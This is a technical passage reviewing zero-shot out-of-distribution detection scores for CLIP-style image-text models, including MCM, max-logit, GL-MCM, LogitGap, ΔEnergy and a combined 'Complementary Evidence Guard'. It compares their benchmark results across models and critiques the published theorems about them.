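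The average is just as misleading for RN50x4. It is worse than ViT-B/16 on average only because it accepts 13.6 points more OOD images on the plant set, and it is marginally better on the other three sets. The smaller ResNet-50 doesn't show this weakness on plants but does much worse on scenes. The two ResNet rows come from different papers, so the difference between them may be partly due to set-up.

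### GL-MCM on a ResNet

With ResNet-50, GL-MCM lowers average FPR95 from MCM's 49.66% to 40.86%, a slightly larger gain than with ViT-B/16. However, the gains come on different OOD sets with the two backbones. GL-MCM would be expected to depend more on the image encoder than MCM does, because it adds the score of the best-matching patch. The table shows how many points lower FPR95 is with GL-MCM than with MCM.

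| Image encoder | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.1 | 9.7 | 11.8 | 13.9 | 8.8 |

With the transformer, patches help most on plants and least on textures. With the ResNet, they cut FPR95 on Textures from 60.00% to 46.12% and leave the plants unchanged. (The paper's text describes the iNaturalist contrast the other way round, but its tables are clear.)

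The patches may explain the result on Textures. ResNet-50 divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, so a surface pattern has 49 chances instead of 196 to resemble part of a listed class. The patch projection is also exact for CLIP's ResNets but not for its transformers. Neither point explains why the benefit disappears for the plants, and Miyai and colleagues leave the difference to future work.

Experiments by Lee and colleagues in 2025 suggest that patches don't fully explain ResNet-50's advantage on Textures. Their score uses extra prompts for unlisted content but no patches, and it also had a lower FPR95 on Textures with ResNet-50 (39.24%) than with ViT-B/16 (47.38%). On average, though, ViT-B/16 had the lower FPR95, at 32.87% against 36.33%.

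### SigLIP 2 and PE-Core

All the models above are versions of CLIP. De la Jara and colleagues also ran their audit on two newer image-text models, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's PE-Core (Perception Encoder), both in the B/16 size. For each group of ID images, the table shows which of MSP, max-logit, energy at τ = 1, MCM and GL-MCM had the lowest FPR95. The six DomainNet styles count as one group.

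| ID set | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | GL-MCM, 53.4 | MCM, 52.1 | GL-MCM, 48.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | GL-MCM, 30.2 | MCM, 19.2 | GL-MCM, 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | max-logit, 14.5 | max-logit, 8.0 | MCM, 8.8 |
| Caltech-101 | MSP, 32.6 | max-logit, 10.9 | max-logit, 12.4 |
| DTD (textures) | max-logit, 64.5 | GL-MCM, 54.0 | max-logit, 35.0 |
| Pascal VOC | GL-MCM, 37.2 | max-logit, 40.1 | GL-MCM, 34.7 |
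| DomainNet | energy, 84.6 | MSP, 83.5 | energy, 81.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | max-logit, 61.6 | max-logit, 39.7 | max-logit, 32.5 |
| MNIST | max-logit, 23.4 | max-logit, 10.0 | max-logit, 3.0 |
| CUB-200 | max-logit, 3.0 | max-logit, 2.0 | max-logit, 1.8 |
| Food-101 | max-logit, 5.2 | max-logit, 3.8 | max-logit, 3.6 |
| Oxford Pets | max-logit, 0.4 | max-logit, 0.1 | max-logit, 0.3 |
| EuroSAT | energy, 16.8 | energy, 9.3 | energy, 4.2 |

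The best score changes with the model in the first seven rows and stays the same in the other six. CLIP and PE-Core have the same best score in eleven of the thirteen rows, so most of the changes come from SigLIP 2. The change on DomainNet means little, because every score accepts more than 80% of the OOD images there with every model.

The GL-MCM results call for particular caution because De la Jara and colleagues took the patch features from a different point in each model. For CLIP, they used projected value features from the last attention layer. For SigLIP 2, they used the patch outputs just before the pooling step, and for PE-Core, the projected outputs of the final layer. SigLIP 2 also received images at 512 pixels instead of 224, which gives it 1,024 patches, compared with 196 for the others. A poor GL-MCM result on SigLIP 2 could reflect the choice of patch features as much as the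 model.

Without GL-MCM, the number of changes falls from seven to five. MCM is then the best of the remaining four scores on both ImageNet sets with all three models, so the ImageNet reversals all come from GL-MCM.

A newer model doesn't help every score equally either. These are the FPR95 averages over the thirteen groups:

| Score | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-logit | 41.3 | 31.1 | 27.1 |
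| GL-MCM | 44.8 | 48.5 | 37.6 |
| MCM | 48.2 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
| MSP | 57.2 | 59.8 | 48.1 |
| Energy (τ = 1) | 63.3 | 56.4 | 58.8 |

Max-logit has the lowest average with each model. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP 2 lowers max-logit's average by ten points and MCM's by less than one, but makes GL-MCM worse. With PE-Core, max-logit and MCM both improve by more than twelve points.

MCM has nearly the same average on SigLIP 2 as on CLIP, but it does better on photographs of objects and far worse on digits. On ImageNet-1k, its FPR95 falls on all five OOD sources, for example from 79.9% to 65.8% on NINCO. On Caltech-101, it falls from 37.5% to 12.5%. With MNIST's digits as ID, MCM's FPR95 rises from 31.5% to 88.9%, while max-logit's falls from 23.4% to 10.0%. MCM fails on satellite images with all three models, with an FPR95 of at least 98.9% on EuroSAT.

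De la Jara and colleagues later extended part of the comparison to three checkpoints from each family, averaging over ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-200, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Max-logit again had the lowest FPR95 in every family:

| Family | Max-logit | MCM | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.78 | 45.83 | 45.76 |
| SigLIP 2 | 32.31 | 59.61 | 61.72 |
| PE-Core | 29.93 | 38.82 | 41.41 |

The CLIP row averages three checkpoints that don't all rank GL-MCM and max-logit the same way. On the same five tasks, ViT-B/16 alone averages 39.4% with GL-MCM and 43.6% with max-logit, so GL-MCM is ahead. Given the family averages, the other two checkpoints must average about 49% with GL-MCM and 36% with max-logit, so max-logit is ahead. GL-MCM's good results on these benchmarks may therefore be partly specific to ViT-B/16, the encoder it was developed on.

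### The average cosine changes with the model

With CLIP, max-logit mostly beat MCM where the average cosine helped to identify ID images. The same idea explains most of the changes between models. For five groups, whether max-logit or MCM does better depends on the model. The table gives the better of the two scores and the average cosine's AUROC, again measured by energy at τ = 1.

| ID set | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | PE-Core |
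|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.5, max-logit | 77.6, max-logit | 54.3, MCM |
| Caltech-101 | 49.1, MCM | 68.8, max-logit | 74.2, max-logit |
| Pascal VOC | 54.3, MCM | 66.8, max-logit | 51.6, MCM |
| DTD | 78.6, max-logit | 63.5, MCM | 76.5, max-logit |
| DomainNet | 38.9, max-logit | 33.3, MCM | 47.1, max-logit |

In every row, MCM wins with the model or models for which the average cosine is least informative. On Caltech-101, for example, the average cosine is no better than guessing with CLIP but fairly useful with the other two models, where max-logit beats MCM.

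A cut-off at 60% AUROC for the average cosine also works reasonably well across models. Max-logit wins in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and ID group above the cut-off, and MCM wins in 11 of the other 14. The explanation in terms of level and sharpness therefore transfers between models better than the rankings do.

### What the sigmoid loss changes

SigLIP 2 also differs from CLIP in how it learned to match images with text. CLIP's contrastive loss makes the texts in a batch compete for each image, and the images compete for each text. SigLIP's loss, as Ham (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Distributional Prompt Learning with Visual Hierarchy for Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection*, explains, treats each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question. Its designers wanted to avoid the large batches and heavy computation of contrastive training. For a pair with cosine similarity s, the model's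 probability of a match is

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s/τ + b))],

where b is a constant that the model learns along with τ. Training penalises a low p for true pairs and a high p for mismatched ones.

This gives the level of the cosines a meaning that CLIP's softmax does not. Suppose all of one image's similarities rise by 0.1. The softmax over texts stays the same, so the image-to-text half of CLIP's loss doesn't change, though the text-to-image half can. Under the sigmoid loss, every p for that image rises, and so does the loss on its mismatched pairs. An image that fits none of the texts should end up with a low p for all of them. Ranking images by their highest p is the same as ranking them by max-logit, since p always increases with s.

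Max-logit should therefore gain more than MCM from the sigmoid loss, and the results are consistent with this. Excluding MNIST, where MCM's collapse would dominate the average, max-logit leads MCM by 11.0 points with SigLIP 2 and by 6.8 points with both CLIP and PE-Core, which was trained with a contrastive loss like CLIP's. This is suggestive, but the comparison is not controlled, because SigLIP 2 also had different training data, additional training objectives and larger input images. Max-logit also improves a great deal with PE-Core, which was trained without a sigmoid loss.

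Ming and colleagues wrote that MCM should suit contrastive image-text models in general, though they tested only CLIP. Parts of their argument don't depend on the training loss. Their theorem makes an assumption about the cosines of OOD images, regardless of how the model learned them, and MCM approximates sharpness in any model whose cosines vary little compared with τ. Lee and colleagues reported that τ = 1 worked well across the backbones they tried.

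Ming and colleagues expected nearly equal cosines because contrastive training spreads embeddings evenly, but that reasoning is less secure. The sigmoid loss also pushes mismatched pairs apart, but it treats each pair separately, and the push almost vanishes once p is close to zero. The audit's error rates don't show whether the embeddings end up evenly spread. They do show that the practical conclusion still holds on ImageNet-1k, though more weakly on the other backbones. MCM's FPR95 is 15.0 points lower than max-logit's with CLIP, 8.9 points lower with PE-Core and only 3.7 points lower with SigLIP 2.

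### Medical image-text models

Medical models keep CLIP's two-encoder design but learn from clinical images and descriptions. Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, compared the scores on three of them, choosing for each field the model that best recognised the ID classes. Each task had two ID classes:

- FLAIR, for eye images, had healthy retinas and diabetic retinopathy as ID, and macular degeneration and glaucoma as OOD.
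- UniMedCLIP, a general medical model, had normal and pneumonia chest X-rays as ID, and COVID-19 pneumonia as OOD.
- QuiltNet, for tissue slides, had benign lung tissue and adenocarcinoma as ID, and squamous cell carcinoma as OOD.

They also tested each model on 300 ImageNet photographs as far-OOD images. Each cell gives the AUROC for the unlisted condition, then for the photographs.

| Score | FLAIR | UniMedCLIP | QuiltNet |
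|---|---|---|---|
| Max-logit | 40.3 / 73.8 | 44.0 / 47.2 | 60.9 / 83.2 |
| Energy | 39.8 / 71.4 | 43.7 / 45.4 | 49.9 / 84.0 |
| MCM | 53.9 / 76.4 | 53.7 / 62.9 | 55.9 / 51.9 |
| GL-MCM | 52.1 / 74.1 | 54.5 / 54.2 | 50.3 / 55.1 |

No score is good at recognising an unlisted condition. MCM does better than max-logit with FLAIR and UniMedCLIP and worse with QuiltNet, but its results are barely above guessing. With about 300 images in each group, chance could move an AUROC near 50% by about five points either way. The X-ray task is also debatable, because COVID-19 pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia, so a detector that accepts it under that label is arguably right.

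The results on photographs are more surprising, since photographs should be easy to tell from tissue slides. With QuiltNet, MCM gets only 51.9%, while max-logit gets 83.2%. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models assign nearly all natural images to a single class. MCM would give such images high scores if their similarity to that class were clearly higher than to the other.

Ju and colleagues say that the right temperature depends on the dataset, as Ming and Li did earlier, but they don't compare different values. For plain MCM, the temperature τ cannot change how the images rank on these tasks, because there are only two classes. The score is then 1 / [1 + exp(−g/τ)], where g is the gap between the two cosines, and it increases with g at every temperature. MCM and MSP are therefore equivalent here. Temperature could matter only with more classes, or for GL-MCM, where it affects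 the balance between the two terms.

The wording of the prompts mattered much more. Ju and colleagues added clinical detail to the class names, such as lesion appearance and diagnostic criteria. The most detailed prompts raised MCM's AUROC for unlisted conditions from 53.9% to 66.7% with FLAIR, from 53.7% to 71.1% with UniMedCLIP and from 55.9% to 63.0% with QuiltNet. With UniMedCLIP, however, the same prompts lowered the AUROC on ImageNet photographs from 62.9% to 35.1%. A general-purpose CLIP model separated those photographs from the medical images with an AUROC of 99%, although it could not classify the medical images.

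## Can a better score be built from the same similarities?

MCM discards the overall level of the cosines, max-logit keeps the offset shared by all of an image's cosines, and energy at τ = 1 depends on little except their average. Three recent proposals combine the same cosines differently. LogitGap compares the best match with only the higher-ranked classes. ΔEnergy measures how much the energy score depends on the best matches. The Complementary Evidence Guard combines several scores and rejects an image that scores poorly on any of them. The first two need only the class names, while the guard also needs about 1,000 unlabelled ID images.

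### LogitGap ignores the worst-matching classes

The version of LogitGap that Liang and colleagues recommend sorts the cosines, keeps the N largest and computes

LogitGap = s_top − the average of the cosines ranked 2 to N.

Setting N = 2 gives the gap to the runner-up, and N = K gives a multiple of sharpness, which is MCM's high-temperature limit. By default, N is 20% of the classes (200 for ImageNet-1k), or 50% for tasks with 10 or 20 classes. Liang and colleagues argue that the lowest-ranked classes mostly add noise because their cosines are similar for ID and OOD images.

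Suppose a task has six classes. One photograph shows a dog in a street, and another shows a fox, which isn't one of the classes. The cosines in this example are invented.

| | Dog (ID) | Fox (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, horse | 0.29, 0.21, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.25, 0.23 |
| truck, ship, plane | 0.16, 0.16, 0.15 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.10 |
| MCM | 0.1831 | 0.1837 |
| LogitGap, N = 6 | 0.114 | 0.120 |
| LogitGap, N = 3 | 0.085 | 0.040 |

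The fox's low cosines with the vehicle names pull down its average, so its best match is far above that average. With N = 3, LogitGap excludes the vehicle names, and the dog scores higher than the fox.

Liang and colleagues also tune N with at most 100 ID images. They create synthetic outliers by mixing the embeddings of ID images from different classes, adding random noise for the larger ID sets. They then choose the N for which the average of the cosines ranked 2 to N is highest for the outliers relative to the ID images. For ImageNet-1k this gives N = 88, close to the 90 to 110 that tuning on real OOD images would have given.

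The table shows FPR95 with CLIP ViT-B/16. The harder sets are again NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD.

| ID set | OOD images | MCM | Max-logit | LogitGap | LogitGap, tuned N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | harder sets | 78.83 | 77.47 | 75.18 | 74.92 |
| ImageNet-1k | far-OOD sets | 43.67 | 64.86 | 43.41 | 41.09 |
| ImageNet-100 | harder sets | 49.94 | 46.68 | 44.16 | 44.16 |
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 6.40 | 8.40 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
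| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 22.60 | 20.20 | 14.00 | 14.20 |

LogitGap beats both older scores in every row, though on the far-OOD sets the default version is only 0.3 points better than MCM. On the harder sets for ImageNet-1k, LogitGap roughly matches GL-MCM's 75.30% without using patches. The gain over MCM depends on the image encoder. On those same sets, LogitGap's FPR95 is 6.0 points lower than MCM's with ViT-L/14 but only 0.3 points lower with ResNet-50.

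### Where the gain comes from

Liang and colleagues credit the improvement both to cutting the classes to N and to avoiding the information loss of a high-temperature softmax. Their results for different values of N separate these two effects. The table gives FPR95 with ImageNet-1k as ID.

| Classes kept | NINCO | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| a handful | 83.26 | 81.80 | 82.49 |
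| about 95 | 77.34 | 71.85 | 75.47 |
| about 495 | 76.74 | 73.55 | 78.26 |
| about 995 | 79.65 | 75.90 | 81.04 |
| MCM, all 1,000 | 79.67 | 75.85 | 80.98 |

When LogitGap uses nearly all the classes, it scores within 0.1 points of MCM on each set. Replacing the softmax with raw differences therefore doesn't help, and the whole improvement comes from dropping the lower-ranked classes. This also means that the MCM baseline's temperature didn't put it at a disadvantage by discarding information. A softmax with τ somewhere between 0.01 and 1 would also give the higher-ranked classes more weight, so tuning τ might achieve part of the gain.

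One experiment seems to contradict this. Liang and colleagues tested sound recordings with CLAP, an audio-text model, using 25 ID and 25 OOD classes. MCM had an FPR95 of 26.40%, MCM restricted to the top five classes had 27.90%, and LogitGap on the top five had 17.50%. They conclude that LogitGap's advantage doesn't come only from restricting the score to the top classes. But a high-temperature softmax over the same five classes should rank the recordings almost exactly as LogitGap does. The ten-point difference suggests that they used a low softmax temperature in this test, which probably did make the baseline worse here.

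### The theorem about LogitGap and MCM

Liang and colleagues also state a theorem that the version of LogitGap with all K classes has a false positive rate no higher than MCM's whenever τ > 2(K − 1). For 1,000 classes this requires a temperature above 1,998, where the two scores rank images almost identically, so the theorem would guarantee very little even if it were true.

The proof uses the sharpness itself as the LogitGap score. Let λ be the MCM threshold and λ_gap the threshold for sharpness.

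1. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so sharpness is at most 2(K − 1)/K.
2. An MCM score is at least 1/K, so sharpness is at most 2(K − 1) times the MCM score.
3. If LogitGap accepts an image, the image's MCM score therefore exceeds λ_gap / [2(K − 1)].
4. If λ_gap / [2(K − 1)] is at least λ, MCM accepts that image too, and the theorem follows.

The condition in step 4 rules out every useful pair of thresholds. If λ is above 1/K, λ_gap has to be above 2(K − 1)/K, which is higher than any image can score, so LogitGap rejects everything. If λ is below 1/K, MCM accepts everything. Neither can happen when both detectors accept 95% of ID images. The bound on τ is also the wrong way round, because the condition implies τ > 2(K − 1) but doesn't follow from it.

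With thresholds set at 95%, the claim is false in general. If two images have the same sharpness, MCM gives a slightly higher score to the one whose other cosines are closer to each other. So one can construct ID and OOD images that MCM separates at a given temperature but LogitGap ranks in the wrong order. The empirical case for LogitGap doesn't depend on the theorem, which also doesn't cover the cut.

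### LogitGap outside ImageNet

All the ID sets in Liang and colleagues' zero-shot image tests above came from ImageNet. In 2026, De la Jara and colleagues ran LogitGap on five tasks, and it did worse than MCM on three of them. The table gives FPR95, and the average weights ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST equally.

| ID set | MCM | LogitGap | Gap with 20% of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 60.0 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
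| ImageNet-200 | 32.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 26.5 | 34.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.4 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| MNIST | 30.8 | 50.7 | 76.7 |
| Average | 42.6 | 50.7 | 60.7 |

The last column always keeps about 20% of the classes, which leaves only one or two competitors on a ten-class task. FPR95 therefore rises on CIFAR-10 and MNIST as the score uses fewer classes. LogitGap's own rule would keep five of the ten classes.

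This is probably because a small or blurry ID image often matches two classes almost equally well. A handwritten 7 may match "1" almost as well as "7", and dropping the poorly matching digits makes the similarity to "1" count for more. The number of classes alone can't explain the result, because ImageNet-10 also has ten classes and LogitGap improves on MCM there.

### ΔEnergy is close to MSP at native scale

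Zhu and colleagues start from the energy score. ΔEnergy sets an image's largest cosine to zero and measures how far the energy falls. It then restores that cosine, does the same with the second-largest, and averages the two falls. For an altered class j, the fall (divided by τ) is

log [exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)] − log [1 + the sum of exp(s_i/τ) over the classes other than j].

The 1 is the altered class's contribution, exp(0/τ). Zhu and colleagues use τ = 0.01, where a single cosine of 0.18 contributes exp(18), or about 66 million, so the 1 hardly matters. Dropping it simplifies the fall to −log(1 − p_j), where p_j is the softmax probability of class j at native scale.

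Altering only the best class would thus give −log(1 − p_top), which ranks images in practically the same order as MSP. With two altered classes, the score is approximately

−½ log [(1 − p_top)(1 − p_second)].

The extra factor somewhat raises the score of an image whose probability is split between two similar names. In the earlier five-class example, the OOD image B had an MSP of 0.759, and the ID image C, which fitted two names almost equally well, had 0.618. Their ΔEnergy scores are 0.77 and 0.72, so the OOD image is still wrongly ranked higher, but by a much smaller margin.

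On Zhu and colleagues' random split of the ImageNet classes, ΔEnergy with two classes altered had an FPR95 of 46.40%, compared with 51.72% for MSP and 53.34% for MCM. Altering only the best class gave 49.60%, and altering three to six gave between 47.23% and 49.97%. They chose two because of these results, so the 46.40% is slightly optimistic.

The gain was smaller when the ID images were sketches, artworks and other unusual pictures of the listed classes, with ΔEnergy at 67.16% and MCM at 70.30%. On the Waterbirds test, Zhu and colleagues report 11.00% for ΔEnergy and 33.62% for MCM. Ming and colleagues had measured 5.87% for MCM on a similar test, so the size of the gain depends on which MCM result is used as the baseline.

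### The claimed guarantee over MCM

Zhu and colleagues state that ΔEnergy has a false positive rate no higher than MCM's if an image's largest cosine is at most τ ln 2. At τ = 0.01, the temperature the method uses, this limit is about 0.007. CLIP's largest cosines are far above that, so practically no image meets the condition.

At τ = 1 the limit is 0.69 and the condition holds, but the theorem isn't useful for judging detection because it compares the two scores at the same threshold λ. The proof shows that ΔEnergy is never larger than MCM under the condition, so fewer OOD images exceed λ, but fewer ID images do too. With 1,000 classes, ΔEnergy at τ = 1 is at most about 0.0003, while every MCM score is at least 0.001. Any λ at which MCM rejects an image would therefore make ΔEnergy reject all images. Dividing MCM by two would give the same guarantee without changing how it ranks images.

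A second theorem states that ΔEnergy gives ID images higher scores than OOD images, and by a wider margin than MCM does. It assumes that the ID image has the larger maximum cosine and that the other classes contribute about equally for both images. If the first assumption held for every pair, max-logit would already separate ID from OOD images perfectly. The wider margin is not an advantage, because only the order of the scores matters.

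The temperature also changes what ΔEnergy measures. At τ = 1 it is roughly the average of the two largest cosines divided by K, so it should behave like max-logit. This may explain an odd result on a task with 116 dog breeds as ID and objects other than animals as OOD. ΔEnergy had an FPR95 of 0.37%, close to max-logit (0.49%) and energy (0.46%) and well below MCM (9.17%) and MSP (63.60%). At native scale, ΔEnergy discards the level of the similarities, so it would be unlikely to do so well with so many similar names. Zhu and colleagues state τ = 0.01 for their zero-shot tests, but this result looks more like one from a higher temperature.

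ΔEnergy requires no training, but Zhu and colleagues also propose EBM, a separate training method that learns prompts from 16 labelled images per class. On the test with sketches and artworks, EBM lowered ΔEnergy's FPR95 from 67.16% to 65.90%. For the older ImageNet suite, the paper reports ΔEnergy only in combination with CSP, a method that adds negative labels from WordNet. The combination therefore uses more than the class names. It reached an FPR95 of 16.22%, against 17.51% for CSP alone.

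### The Complementary Evidence Guard

LogitGap and native-scale ΔEnergy both discard the overall level of the similarities, so neither can make up for what MCM misses on birds or pets. The Complementary Evidence Guard, from De la Jara and colleagues, instead keeps an existing score and checks level and sharpness alongside it.

1. Compute the base score, a level measure and a sharpness measure for 1,000 unlabelled ID images.
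2. For a new image, convert each of the three values to a percentile among those ID images.
3. Take the lowest of the three percentiles as the final score, and accept the image if it reaches λ.

The level measure combines the whole image's largest cosine with the average of the largest cosines from ten confident patches. The sharpness measure combines the whole image's sharpness with the maximum of a smoothed map of patch sharpness. The guard therefore uses patches even when the base score is plain MCM.

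In this invented example, the task lists bird species and the base score is MCM.

| Image | MCM percentile | Level percentile | Sharpness percentile | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed bird (ID) | 30 | 60 | 35 | 30 | 42 |
| Street scene (OOD) | 80 | 1 | 75 | 1 | 52 |
| Feather-like pattern (OOD) | 12 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

MCM alone would accept all three images with a threshold at the 5th percentile. The guard rejects the street scene because its similarity to the bird names would be unusually low for an ID image, and it rejects the pattern because no name or region stands out. Averaging the percentiles would rank the street scene above the bird.

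Each extra check can also reject ID images, so λ has to fall to keep accepting 95% of them. λ would stay at the 5th percentile if the three checks always rejected the same ID images, but would fall to about the 1.7th if they never overlapped, because each could then reject only a third of the 5%. With a lower λ, an OOD image must be more extreme on one measure before the guard rejects it.

The table gives FPR95 with CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over the same five tasks with the same weights as before.

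| Base score | Alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 42.6 | 30.5 |
| Max-logit | 40.2 | 30.1 |
| Energy (τ = 1) | 68.0 | 32.1 |
| GL-MCM | 38.1 | 28.8 |
| LogitGap | 50.7 | 31.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 40.0 | 21.7 |

The choice of base score matters much less with the guard, which is expected because all the combinations share two of their three measures. Mahalanobis does best, but fitting it requires an additional 1,000 unlabelled ID images.

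The gains vary across tasks. For MCM, FPR95 falls from 82.4% to 56.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 30.8% to 16.0% on MNIST, but only from 60.0% to 53.9% on ImageNet-1k. For GL-MCM on ImageNet-1k, FPR95 falls only from 53.1% to 52.7%, and AUROC gets slightly worse.

### Controls for the guard

To check whether adding just any measure would have helped, De la Jara and colleagues combined MCM with entropy, the variance of the cosines or random noise under the same rule. The average FPR95 rose from 42.6% to 47.2% with either entropy or variance, and to 54.1% with noise. Noise hurts because it rejects ID images at random, which forces λ down. Adding only the sharpness measure lowered the average to 37.5%, and adding only the level measure lowered it to 32.0%, close to the 30.5% from adding both.

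This fits the explanation of what MCM lacks. With CLIP, 81% of the guard's corrections of MCM errors came from the level measure. Measuring level by the average cosine instead of the best match was less effective and gave 35.6%.

For most scores, adding the information matters more than taking the minimum. Averaging the three percentiles gave 32.6% with MCM and 31.9% with max-logit, both within about two points of the results from taking the minimum. With energy, averaging gave 47.7%, because a poor base score keeps a third of the weight. Simes' and Fisher's methods, two standard ways of combining statistical tests, did slightly better than the minimum on average. The patches contribute more than the choice of rule. Without them, the guard reached 35.8% with MCM.

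De la Jara and colleagues developed the measures and settings on smaller samples of these same five tasks, so the fall from 42.6% to 30.5% is not independent evidence, even though the final evaluation used the full test sets. They fixed the settings before trying two newer models, and MCM's average fell by 14.3 points with SigLIP 2 and 8.6 points with PE-Core. But results got worse for five of the ten model and task combinations, including both ImageNet tasks with SigLIP 2.

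### When the guard makes detection worse

The guard makes detection worse when one of its measures is unreliable for the task and the base score is already good. With CLIP on EuroSAT's satellite images, the guard raised energy's FPR95 from 16.8% to 24.1%. Sharpness is misleading there, so checking it forces λ down without catching many OOD images. With PE-Core on DTD, the guard raised max-logit's FPR95 from 35.0% to 49.2%.

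Such cases are common outside the original model. De la Jara and colleagues tried the guard with MCM, max-logit and GL-MCM on nine checkpoints from the three model families, on all five tasks. Of the 135 results, 76 improved, 55 got worse and four hardly changed. On average the results improved by 5.7 points, but in the worst case the guard made the result 16.0 points worse.

Max-logit benefits least. The next table shows FPR95 averaged over the thirteen groups of ID images in the wider audit. The last column gives the range across the five base scores tested there: MSP, max-logit, energy, MCM and GL-MCM.

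| Model | Max-logit alone | Max-logit with the guard | All five scores with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 41.3 | 33.8 | 32.7–35.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 31.1 | 32.4 | 32.4–39.4 |
| PE-Core | 27.1 | 28.2 | 28.2–32.5 |

Every guarded score beats max-logit alone by at least six points with CLIP, but max-logit alone beats all of them with the two newer models. Max-logit alone also doesn't require calibration images or patches.

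A softer version gives two thirds of the weight to the base score's percentile and one third to the minimum. It improved 110 of the same 135 results and worsened 14 by at most about one point each, but its average gain was only 1.5 points. De la Jara and colleagues chose these weights after seeing where the full guard failed, and they describe the results as development evidence rather than confirmation.
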